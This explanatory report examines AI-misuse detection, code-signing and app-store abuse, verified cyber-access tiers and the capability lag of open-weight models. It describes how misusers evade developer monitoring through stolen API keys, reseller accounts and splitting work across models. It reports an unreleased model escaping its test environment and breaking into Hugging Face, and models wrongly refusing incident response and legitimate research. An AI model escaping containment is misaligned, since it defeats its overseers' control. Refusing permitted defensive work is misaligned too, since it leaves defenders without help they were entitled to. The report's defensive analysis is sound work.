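Investigators can also recognise operations in which no single request looks harmful, a problem Glukhov and colleagues described in theory. One Russia-based user asked for supplier lists, price enquiries and tender documents. Anthropic concluded from the account as a whole that the user was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers, and hiding where the goods were going to evade European trade controls. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these personas talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the model almost never declined to continue.

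Some of the cases would have been hard to stop by other means. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. This automates the private testing that has long weakened signature scanners. But because the group used a hosted model, it left records that Anthropic could find.

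OpenAI's investigations have followed a similar course. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts uncovered a much larger operation, built around a supposed expert institute based in Israel. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian campaign set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. These recruits seem to have written much of what the centre published without AI. OpenAI could close the campaign's ChatGPT accounts, but much of the campaign's work did not depend on them.

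Another reason developers often see only part of an operation is that attackers may use different AI models for different stages of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. The dating studio, for example, used Claude for conversations, a small model from another developer for suggested replies and a third model for pictures. Each developer would have seen activity that looked less suspicious than the whole. Companies can share what they find, as Anthropic did in this case, but usually only after one of them has become suspicious.

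Google can draw on a wider range of evidence. CyberInsider reports that Google's threat report for the third quarter of 2026 combined detections on its own platforms, tracking of known attackers, and investigations by Mandiant, its incident response business. Mandiant's investigations begin with a victim, so they can reveal misuse that no AI developer noticed, including misuse of other companies' models. In less than six hours, one financially motivated attacker used a team of AI agents to build and launch a large operation to steal login details. A developer that reviews suspicious accounts once a day could fail to notice such an operation until it was over.

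SecurityBrief also reports that Google disrupted several of these campaigns by disabling accounts and other resources, and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous multi-agent systems.

### Stolen accounts and missing records

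Pooling evidence by account works only if each account belongs to one person or organisation. Anthropic found a reseller's account that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In a case involving software for attack drones, Anthropic linked nine accounts to the same small team. The team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so a review of those eight alone would have found nothing wrong.

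Criminals also steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. One activist hacker used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, which mixed the hacker's traffic with that of the keys' owners. A separate group used a victim's key for about three weeks. The monitor attributes the harmful requests to a legitimate customer, so a ban would punish the victim of the theft.

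Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the developer does not keep the content of their exchanges. These agreements protect business secrets and personal data, but they also prevent the developer from reviewing an account's history. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide content. After Anthropic banned its accounts, the operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic now argues that to provide its most capable biological tools safely, it will need to retain some data and check users and their institutions.

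### The misuse that nobody finds

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* presents Anthropic's report as encouraging because the company detected and disrupted the attempts it describes. But the report can include only operations that somebody detected, so its case studies could look much the same whether Anthropic had found 10 per cent of serious misuse or 90 per cent. The count of 832 banned accounts doesn't settle this either, because nobody knows how many others deserved a ban.

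The report does contain some evidence of missed misuse. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside researchers. The month-long use of stolen keys also shows that detection can be slow. Only one case in the report, a case of distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Those models' safeguards may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have been better at avoiding detection, and the number of known cases cannot show which.

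The developer could get a better estimate by paying testers to carry out realistic but harmless imitations of misuse from ordinary-looking accounts. If its investigators noticed only 6 of 20 imitations, they would probably miss many real cases too. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely the testers' behaviour resembled that of real attackers.

False positives are hard to count too, because even investigators may not be able to establish what a user intended. Anthropic's five biological cases all involved working scientists, and the company does not assert that any of them meant harm. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It banned several of the scientists for using Claude from unsupported countries, which is much easier to prove than an intention to build a weapon.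 Such a ban can be correct under the company's rules but still be weak evidence that the monitor has found a dangerous person.

### When safeguards stop defenders

Security teams increasingly use AI models to examine malware and investigate attacks, so a model that wrongly refuses can slow their efforts to limit harm. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article from Cisco's security research group Talos, recounts that Hugging Face asked its usual hosted model to help investigate, but the model refused. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

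Bianco calls this friction a "safety penalty" and argues that only defenders face it, since attackers can choose models that rarely refuse. He adds that hosted models' restrictions were once worth accepting because those models reasoned better, but open-weight models have closed most of that gap. One incident cannot show how often refusals delay an investigation, and attackers lose something when a safeguard works. One researcher in an unsupported country, working on bird flu, could get help only from Anthropic's weakest models because filters blocked the work on stronger ones. Still, the incident shows that a wrongful refusal can do far more harm than briefly annoying the user.

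A low average rate of wrongful refusals can hide a much higher rate among security teams. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 50,000 of 100 million exchanges, or 0.05 per cent, and half of those refusals affect security teams. If the teams account for only 100,000 exchanges, the filter wrongly refuses a quarter of their requests. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is likely because security work contains a lot of what the filter is built to detect, including malicious code, stolen passwords and descriptions of attacks. Developers would learn more by measuring refusals separately for each profession.

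Attackers have also started to exploit refusals. WeLiveSecurity reports that some malware now includes text meant to make AI analysis tools refuse to examine it.

Developers can reduce wrongful refusals by giving vetted defenders less restricted access. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse legitimate requests and to have another model ready. Hugging Face could switch quickly because running open-weight models is part of its business, but he doubts most organisations could do the same during an attack.

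## Code signing and app-store review

Code signing and app-store review rely more on knowing who made a program than scanners and monitors do, which have to recognise harm in a file or in a program's behaviour. A device can block software from unknown publishers without analysing it, and a store can reject a banned developer's next app before any customer sees it. Both defences depend on how carefully someone checks publishers and how quickly they can withdraw trust from a malicious one.

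### The chain of trust

Code signing relies on certificate authorities, companies that check publishers' identities and vouch for them. On Windows, it works as follows:

1. The publisher generates a pair of linked cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and lets anyone see the public key.
2. A certificate authority checks the publisher's identity and issues a certificate, a small file containing the publisher's name and public key. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key.
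3. The publisher computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the finished program and signs the hash with its private key.
4. The publisher distributes the program together with the signature and certificate.
5. The user's device computes the hash again and uses the public key to check that it matches the one the publisher signed.
6. The device checks who issued the certificate. A second authority may have vouched for the first, so the device follows the chain until it reaches a root certificate, one that it already trusts.

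*Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) found that Windows 10 came with 28 root certificates for code signing, from 14 authorities. Any authority can issue a certificate for any publisher, so one careless authority weakens the whole system.

Certificates usually expire after one to three years. A publisher can have an independent service add a timestamp, which proves that the publisher signed the program while the certificate was valid. The signature then remains valid after the certificate expires, so the publisher doesn't have to sign old programs again. Malware authors can use timestamps too.

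### What a signature proves

If all the checks succeed, someone with the publisher's private key signed the program and nobody has changed it since. A criminal therefore can't add malware to a popular program without breaking its signature. But a signed program can still be unsafe, because the authority checks the publisher's identity rather than the software, and a publisher can sign malware as easily as anything else.

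Many users take a signature to mean more than this. When a program asks for administrator rights, Windows displays the name of a verified publisher, which can look like a recommendation. Some security products have made a similar mistake. Kim and colleagues attached invalid signatures to five ransomware samples that almost every scanner recognised. Thirty-four of the scanners they tested then missed at least one of the ten resulting files, even though a proper check would have shown that the signatures did not match. Kim and colleagues think the scanners gave signed files lower priority to save time.

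Most malware authors did not sign their code. Only about one in 67 of the files that Symantec's antivirus products detected was signed, and that count includes adware. Windows lets people run unsigned programs, usually after a warning, so an author who can persuade the victim to ignore the warning does not need a certificate.

### Stolen keys and false identities

Kim and colleagues studied how malware authors obtained valid signatures, using records from 10.9 million computers with Symantec products. They removed adware and similar programs, whose makers often sign under their own names, and kept only files that at least 20 scanners had flagged. This left 189 correctly signed malware files and 111 certificates.

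The researchers inferred the probable cause of each case from what else the certificate had signed. If it had also signed harmless programs, the malware author had probably stolen the key from a real publisher. If it had signed only malware, the author had probably deceived the certificate authority. The researchers also used business registers to help check whether the named company was real.

| Probable cause | Certificates | Share revoked by 2017 |
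|---|---:|---:|
| Stolen private key | 72 | 15.3% |
| Certificate issued to someone impersonating a real company | 22 | 40.9% |
| Certificate issued to a shell company | 5 | 80.0% |

In three other cases, malware called Induc had infected developers' computers and inserted itself into programs as they were being built. The developers then unknowingly signed and distributed the infected programs. The team found Induc on 93,016 machines, 180 of which belonged to developers. Nine certificates remained unexplained.

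The best-known case of stolen keys is Stuxnet, a worm whose creators signed parts of it with keys from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. Many thefts needed less sophistication. One publisher told Kim and colleagues that all its developers had access to the machines that stored its keys. Of the eight publishers that replied to the team's enquiries, five had not known about the abuse. Impersonation can be even harder for the victim to notice. One certificate named a Korean delivery company that had apparently never released any software, so it had no reason to look for programs signed in its name.

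Authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 certificates, and they revoked stolen ones least often. One likely reason is that revoking a stolen certificate can also invalidate the real publisher's software, whereas revoking a shell company's certificate affects no legitimate customers.

Criminals can also buy certificates. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Gates and colleagues, 2018) investigated four leading black-market sellers. *The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) cites prices of $350 to $1,000 for an ordinary certificate and $1,600 to $3,000 for one that requires stricter identity checks. The stricter checks raised the price but did not stop the trade.

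### Slow and ineffective revocation

A certificate authority that learns of abuse is supposed to revoke the certificate and publish the revocation. *The Broken Shield* checked authorities' revocation lists every day from April to September 2017 and found 2,617 newly revoked certificates. It could link 254 of these to malware with a known date of first detection. On average, revocation came 171.4 days after that date. The median was 38 days, and a few very long delays, of up to 1,553 days, raised the average.

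Industry rules gave authorities seven days to revoke a certificate after someone reported the abuse. The study measured the delay from the day a scanner first detected the malware, so part of it may have passed before anyone told the authority. But the study also left out certificates that nobody ever revoked. *Certified Malware* had estimated that about 80 per cent of abused certificates were still unrevoked more than five years after they were first used to sign malware.

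Authorities cannot revoke certificates that nobody has reported. To estimate how many abused certificates existed, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count wild animals:

N = (n₁ × n₂) / p

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of abused certificates in two separate collections, p is the number in both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one company finds 100 abused certificates, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The second company found a fifth of the first company's certificates, so its 80 are probably about a fifth of all abused certificates, which puts the total at about 400. Together the companies have found 160 and missed about 240.

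With real data from Symantec and VirusTotal, the estimate ranged from 1,004 to 1,786 unrevoked certificates, on average 2.74 times as many as the two collections contained. The true number was probably higher, because security companies share samples, which lowers the estimate.

Timestamps make revocation harder still. The authority must choose the date from which it applies, and timestamped programs signed before then stay valid. If a thief signs malware in March but the authority chooses a date in June, the malware still passes. Choosing the day the certificate was issued would solve this, but would also invalidate all the publisher's honest software. Kim and colleagues examined 891 certificates with later revocation dates and found that 45 had dates that were too late, which left 250 malicious files valid. (The paper's summary gives higher figures, of 62 certificates and 402 files.)

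A user's device also has to learn about the revocation. Under the industry's rules, a device that cannot check a certificate should treat the program as unsigned. Windows 7 and Windows 10 trusted it instead. This lets people run software offline, but revocations stop working if an authority's server disappears. Thirteen revocation lists were unreachable throughout the study. One list's web address had lapsed, and anyone could have bought it.

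### Certificates that nobody can revoke

*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, found little sign of improvement. It covered 3.2 million signed malicious Windows files, most of them signed after 2017. Malware authors had used 11,797 certificates from trusted authorities. The authorities had revoked only 2,072 of these, or 17.6 per cent. The revocation rate in *Certified Malware* was 24 per cent, but the two collections differ too much to prove a decline.

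Zhao and colleagues found that 91,346 of the 228,206 malware files signed with certificates from trusted authorities still passed Windows' signature check when tested. Antivirus products may block many of these files anyway, because the study included only files that at least three scanners had flagged.

Some abused certificates have become impossible to revoke. Windows expects an authority to sign its revocation list with the same intermediate certificate that it used to issue the abused one. Once the intermediate certificate expires, the standards the authority follows may require it to destroy the key. It then can't add anything to the list, while timestamps keep the malware's signature valid indefinitely. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates". They found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates met these conditions, and one major authority confirmed that this problem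 had prevented it from revoking a certificate.

Even a prompt revocation achieves little if the same person can get another certificate. After scanners detected one attacker's malware in June 2021, the certificate authority Sectigo revoked his or her first two certificates. The attacker then used false identities to get 16 more from Sectigo, which revoked only seven of them. Industry rules require certificate authorities to refuse applicants known to have signed malware on purpose, but an applicant can return under a slightly different name. Some names differed only in punctuation, or had a capital I in place of a lower-case l. AI developers have a similar problem when a banned user opens a new account.

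An attacker may also target the certificate authority itself. In 2017, Kim and colleagues listed this as a serious threat but found no example in their data. In July 2026, the Russian news report *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года* (Antipov, 2026) described how hackers had reached a system at DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, through a screenshot in a support request. Its title refers to 75 stolen signatures and a 2008 trojan (malware disguised as something harmless). Careful checks on publishers do not protect against an intruder who can get signatures without applying for them.

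### Allowing only approved software

Code-signing failures matter most on devices that accept any program with a valid signature. An organisation can instead block all software except specific files it has approved or software from publishers it trusts.

Approving software file by file gives the most control but takes the most work. Suppose a company uses 300 programs from 60 publishers, and each program is updated once a month. The company would have to approve 3,600 new files a year. If it approved the 60 publishers instead, it could accept their updates automatically, but it would also accept malware signed with a key stolen from any of them.

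Either kind of list makes private testing much less useful to malware authors, because a version that gets past a scanner still won't be on the list. The method suits computers that do the same few jobs every day, such as cash machines, but is much less practical for programmers, who constantly create new software. It also does not stop intruders who live off the land, using tools the organisation has already approved.

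### How app stores control what people install

App stores brought a similar rule to ordinary users, with the store's operator deciding what to approve. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, contrasts Android users' freedom to install apps from anywhere with the much tighter limits on iPhones. A typical store combines four controls:

- **Developer accounts.** Developers register before submitting apps, and the operator can close the accounts of those who break its rules.
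- **Review.** Automated tools scan each app and may run it in a test environment. Human reviewers look at some apps more closely.
- **Sandboxing.** The operating system keeps each app away from other apps' data and requires permission for things like using the camera. This sandbox restricts the app on the user's own device, unlike the ones analysts use to study malware.
- **Remote removal.** The operator can withdraw an app from the store and, in some cases, disable or delete copies that people have already installed.

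An app may hide its malicious behaviour until review is over, as malware can in an analyst's sandbox. Sandboxing and remote removal limit the damage when review fails. App-store operators' totals of rejected apps and closed accounts cannot show how many malicious apps got through, so researchers have to examine what people install. AI companies' counts of banned users likewise cannot show how much misuse went undetected.

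### Where unwanted Android apps come from

Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, studied 12 million Android devices that ran a large security company's software between June and September 2019. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four scanners flagged it, so the term covers adware and other nuisances as well as malware. For a large sample of installations, they could tell which program had installed the app:

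| Source of the app | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Distinct app files that were unwanted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google Play, the official store | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Alternative stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and transfers from old phones | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Package installers, mostly used for manual installation | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
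| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play had one of the lowest rates of unwanted apps but still supplied two thirds of all unwanted installs, because people installed so many apps from it. Anyone trying to reduce the total number of unwanted installs therefore had good reason to improve Google's review further, even though almost every other large source was riskier.

How much riskier alternative stores are than Google Play depends on the measure. Kotzias and colleagues describe them as five times as risky, based on the last column, which counts each file once however many people installed it. The two columns of install shares give a smaller gap. Alternative stores' share of unwanted installs was 1.8 times their share of all installs, and Google Play's was about 0.8 times, so an install from an alternative store was a little over twice as likely to be unwanted as one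 from Google Play. By the same calculation, an install by a phone maker's or carrier's own software was about 19 times as likely. The user often cannot remove such software, and a store's review does nothing to stop it.

Kotzias and colleagues attribute Google Play's low rate to its defences. The study does not prove this, because people who use other stores may look for different apps, including pirated ones. But the differences between alternative stores suggest that the quality of vetting matters. In Amazon's store, 0.7 per cent of the files were unwanted, compared with 11.7 per cent in Huawei's and 10.5 per cent in the Iranian store Bazaar.

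It is less clear that gatekeeping made Android safer than Windows, where people commonly install programs from the web. At least one unwanted app appeared on 18.3 per cent of the Android devices during the four months, compared with 15 per cent of a large company's Windows computers in an earlier study of the same length. Kotzias and colleagues conclude that Android does not seem to be safer in this respect. The comparison is rough, because a company's IT staff can restrict what employees install, while most phone owners decide for themselves. It also measures how often people encountered unwanted apps rather than how much harm the apps did, which Android's sandbox may have limited.

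### Malware with an official endorsement

A store's approval can help the malware that gets through. Kotzias and colleagues point out that developers of unwanted apps have a strong incentive to get into Google Play, because it gives their apps visibility and a good reputation. The most widespread malware family in the study, Necro, reached more than 680,000 of the devices. CamScanner, a popular document scanner on Google Play, was one of the apps that carried it. Its developers said the malware came from another company's advertising code that they had built into the app. Checking the developers' identity would not have revealed the malware.

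Some developers also spread their apps across several accounts. One company had at least six on Google Play, so if Google removed the apps in one account, those in the others could remain available.

*Experts warn Microsoft Store infiltrated by fake 2FA and AI apps* (Fadilpašić, December 2026) reported that four malicious apps had also got into Microsoft's official store. Some posed as tools for two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. People who installed these were probably trying to make their accounts safer, and had followed the usual advice to use an official store.

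### Google's checks on developers outside its store

Android apps are also signed, but their signatures prove less than those on Windows. Most Android developers create their own certificates, and no authority confirms their names. The signature shows only that an update comes from the holder of the same key as the original app. If that key is public, anyone can sign an update. In the 2019 study, about 1.8 million devices had apps signed with a test key that anyone could download.

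Google is starting to require Android developers to prove their identity and register their apps, including those they distribute outside Google's own store. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, says the aim is to stop malicious developers from "hiding behind anonymity". Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*, reports that the rules took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google will start extending them to all countries in January 2027 and to every source of apps over the following months.

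Google (2025) had said that the September requirement would cover every app installed on certified devices in the four countries, but the first stage began with only seven stores, including Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. In the 2019 data, between 0.6 and 2.8 per cent of the files from these five named stores were unwanted, a far smaller share than in the worst stores, so the rules began where the risk was already fairly low.

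People can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls an "advanced flow". This takes many steps and a 24-hour wait (Simons, 2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). Google says it wants to protect people from scams in which a criminal persuades the victim to install an app. The delay could help by giving the victim time to think or ask for advice.

According to Google, registered apps already account for more than 99 per cent of Android installs, so the rule will probably affect few ordinary installations. The figure is weak evidence of safety, however, because malware could make up a large share of the rest and registered apps can also be harmful. Criminals have obtained Windows certificates through impersonation and shell companies for years, and may register Android apps in the same way. Registration should still make it harder for them to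 distribute malware, especially if Google can recognise a banned developer who returns under a new name.

The rule also gives Google a say over apps that never pass through its store. The campaign Keep Android Open overstates the restrictions when it objects that developers everywhere will have to register with Google, accept its contract, pay a fee and show government identification, "with no opt-out". Users have the advanced flow, and Pogorelec reports that students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying or showing official identification. But a volunteer who wants to offer a free app to the general public, with the normal installation process, will need Google's approval even if the app is only available outside Google's store. Whatever its reasons for introducing the rule, Google will hold this power over some developers it competes with.

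## Verified access to AI models and the spread of downloadable ones

Verified access checks the people who use an AI model, much as certificate authorities and app stores check the people who publish software. It suits cybersecurity, where filtering is hard because attackers and defenders both look for exploitable flaws. The checks could fail in the same ways as code signing. People who cannot pass them can also download an open-weight model, which is usually a few months behind the best hosted models but can be used without verification.

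### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release widely. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure important software first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) puts the original group at about 50, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. The 150 that joined in June included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, let vetted security teams use Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards.

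Anthropic merged the two schemes in October. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models block most cyber work, although developers can still use those models for everyday tasks such as reviewing code. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, describes three tiers for people who need more:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
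|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, developing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

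All three tiers include Mythos models, so an independent researcher can now apply to use a successor to the model that only about 50 organisations could use in April, though with tighter safeguards than in the higher tiers.

### What Anthropic checks, relaxes and records

An individual applicant needs government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For the Defense tier, applicants then describe their security work, accept the terms and confirm that they protect their accounts properly.

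The Red Team tier also requires evidence of competence. An established testing firm needs one recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. It must also provide a client reference or a redacted report or contract from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm with an independent source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

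Applicants for the Specialized tier must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government.

Approval relaxes only the cyber safeguards. The filters on biology stay in place, and no tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or requests with a stated malicious purpose. Members may still encounter refusals of permitted work.

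In return, members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data, and its staff can review exchanges that automated monitors flag. But organisations that already have a data retention exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can use the programme internally with zero data retention. This protects their secrets but makes misuse harder to investigate. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a newer system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Once it is generally available, eligible organisations will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control.

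Members may use the relaxed models only for their own organisation's security unless Anthropic separately approves each service they offer to customers. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers prompt the model themselves. It can narrow or withdraw a member's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI initially opened its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, to more people than could use Mythos Preview, which went to roughly 40 organisations according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026). OpenAI wanted to make its tools widely available for defence while keeping attackers out, and users who passed stricter checks could get more capable versions.

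By the time of GPT-5.5, OpenAI had three levels of access. The default model had standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with more precise safeguards for work such as malware analysis. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was a more permissive version that came with stronger verification and account controls. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI had added "Blue" and "Red" tiers to Daybreak, its security project.

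The two companies' policies have since become more alike. Anthropic now accepts individuals, while OpenAI at first limited its November model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the limit to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. A tester with permission to attack one network should therefore have less reason to worry that the model will attack another. This helps prevent accidents but offers less protection against a user who lies about having permission, because the user sets the scope.

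### The suspension of June 2026

The US government's intervention over Fable 5 in June 2026 also affected Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), a White House directive of 12 June banned foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. In response, Anthropic paused both models for all users.

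The sudden loss of access frustrated customers in the security and technology industries, who were starting to rely on such models to find and fix flaws, and it came just as Anthropic was hoping to give more businesses access. Nationality is also a poor guide to who is dangerous. Read literally, the ban covered European defenders and foreign employees of American security companies. Ten days earlier, SiliconANGLE had cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access to Mythos Preview.

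Fable 5 returned after almost three weeks. Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for scanning code, by 21 August, when the company published *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The government has a narrower role in the Specialized tier, announced in October, than it had in the June ban. Officials help to assess particular organisations, whereas the ban excluded all foreign nationals.

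If a developer can't tell which users it has to exclude, it may have to cut off everyone, much as revoking a stolen certificate can disable the real publisher's software. Better records of who uses a model would let the developer respond more precisely, but users would have to give up more privacy.

### Stolen accounts and false applicants

Stolen keys were the most common cause of code-signing abuse, and criminals already use stolen API keys and resold accounts to reach ordinary AI models. Verified accounts should attract criminals even more, because those accounts give access to models that refuse fewer requests.

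Anthropic limits how long a thief can use a stolen key by requiring Defense members' API keys to expire within seven days. If thefts are equally likely throughout the week, a stolen key will work for another three and a half days on average. Under this rule, the activist hacker who used stolen keys for a month would have needed at least five in succession. From 15 December 2026, the Defense tier will no longer allow long-lived keys and will require sign-in methods that resist phishing.

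These rules protect less against an intruder who controls an approved employee's computer, or an employee who chooses to misuse the model. For the two higher tiers, organisations must confirm that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use. Anthropic's software can check some requirements, such as those on keys, but for others Anthropic relies on the organisation's confirmation.

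The limits on user numbers help contain the risk. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members will move into the Specialized tier. If all 200 or so joined and each filled its 25 places, about 5,000 people would have the least restricted access. That is few enough to monitor closely, but probably too many to assume that they are all honest and have secure computers.

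Front organisations are likely to be a second problem, as they were for certificate authorities. The Russian campaign that created a fake research centre in Latin America shows that some groups already put considerable effort into false institutions, although that centre was built to spread propaganda.

The Defense tier looks the most exposed to dishonest applicants, because it requires proof of identity but little proof of competence, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. The evidence required for the Red Team tier is harder to fake. One accepted credential, a public credit for finding a flaw, may become less informative as AI makes flaws easier to find. But stricter rules would also exclude honest applicants, such as independent researchers, who often lack the paperwork of a large company and already cannot apply for the two higher tiers.

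### Quick revocation and borrowed prestige

Revoking access should work much better than revoking certificates did, because an AI developer can immediately close an account on its own servers. The developer can also act against one user or group within an organisation, so it has less reason than a certificate authority to hesitate for fear of harming honest customers.

Noticing abuse will probably take longer than revoking access. An approved tester's normal work includes writing attack tools, so behaviour that would look alarming on an ordinary account is weak evidence of abuse. To distinguish an authorised test from a real attack, the developer may need to know who owns the target, which a conversation does not always reveal. Attack tools the model has already produced also keep working after the account is closed, much as the signatures on timestamped malware stayed valid after the certificate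 expired.

Banned users may also return, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did. Anthropic lets applicants it turns down for verified access try again after seven days. This is fair to people who only lacked a document, but it gives impostors another chance. Identity checks should make repeated attempts easier to recognise than they were for certificate authorities.

Some companies already seem to present verification as a mark of quality. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, an announcement by a security vendor, describes acceptance as "an independent read on how we operate, not a marketing badge". Hypernative (2026), which protects cryptocurrency businesses, said that such verification "is not a formality" and that the company's record had earned it.

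Both companies may deserve their reputations, but Anthropic reviews applicants to decide whether to trust them with a model, not whether their products are safe or effective. Taking membership as an endorsement of those products is similar to the mistake Windows users made when they took a verified publisher's name as a recommendation. The risk for customers is modest, but it could grow if buyers or insurers begin to rely on membership instead of doing their own checks.

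### The models that anyone can download

A person who fails every check can still use an open-weight model, just as someone blocked by one hosted model can try one with weaker safeguards. The effectiveness of the checks therefore depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the restricted ones.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with hosted ones in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically minded novice to expert level, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best hosted models released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated company networks. One network had about 20 computers and required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

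CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities matched those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In October, the research group Epoch AI compared a newer version, GLM-5.3, with earlier hosted models. Barry reported the result in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026) calculated the lag in general ability on 3 December for Kimi K3.1 Pro, also Chinese, and for Amazon's Ergo in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

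| Estimate | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| AISI, July | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber evaluations | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Barry, October | Index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

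AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its own method the gap had narrowed. Epoch's longer estimate does not show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch uses different tests and a different way of counting. AISI counts the time between the two models' releases, while Epoch counts back from October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release.

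Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index. GPT-5.4, from March, scored 157, and two models from April, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, scored 162 and 165. The best hosted models had reached 171 by October. Some scores rest on only a few tests, so small differences may not mean much.

AISI's results probably understate what open-weight models can do, because its testers did not try to optimise them. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not guarantee success against a well-protected company. AISI also warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, such as biology.

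### Cheap to run and impossible to recall

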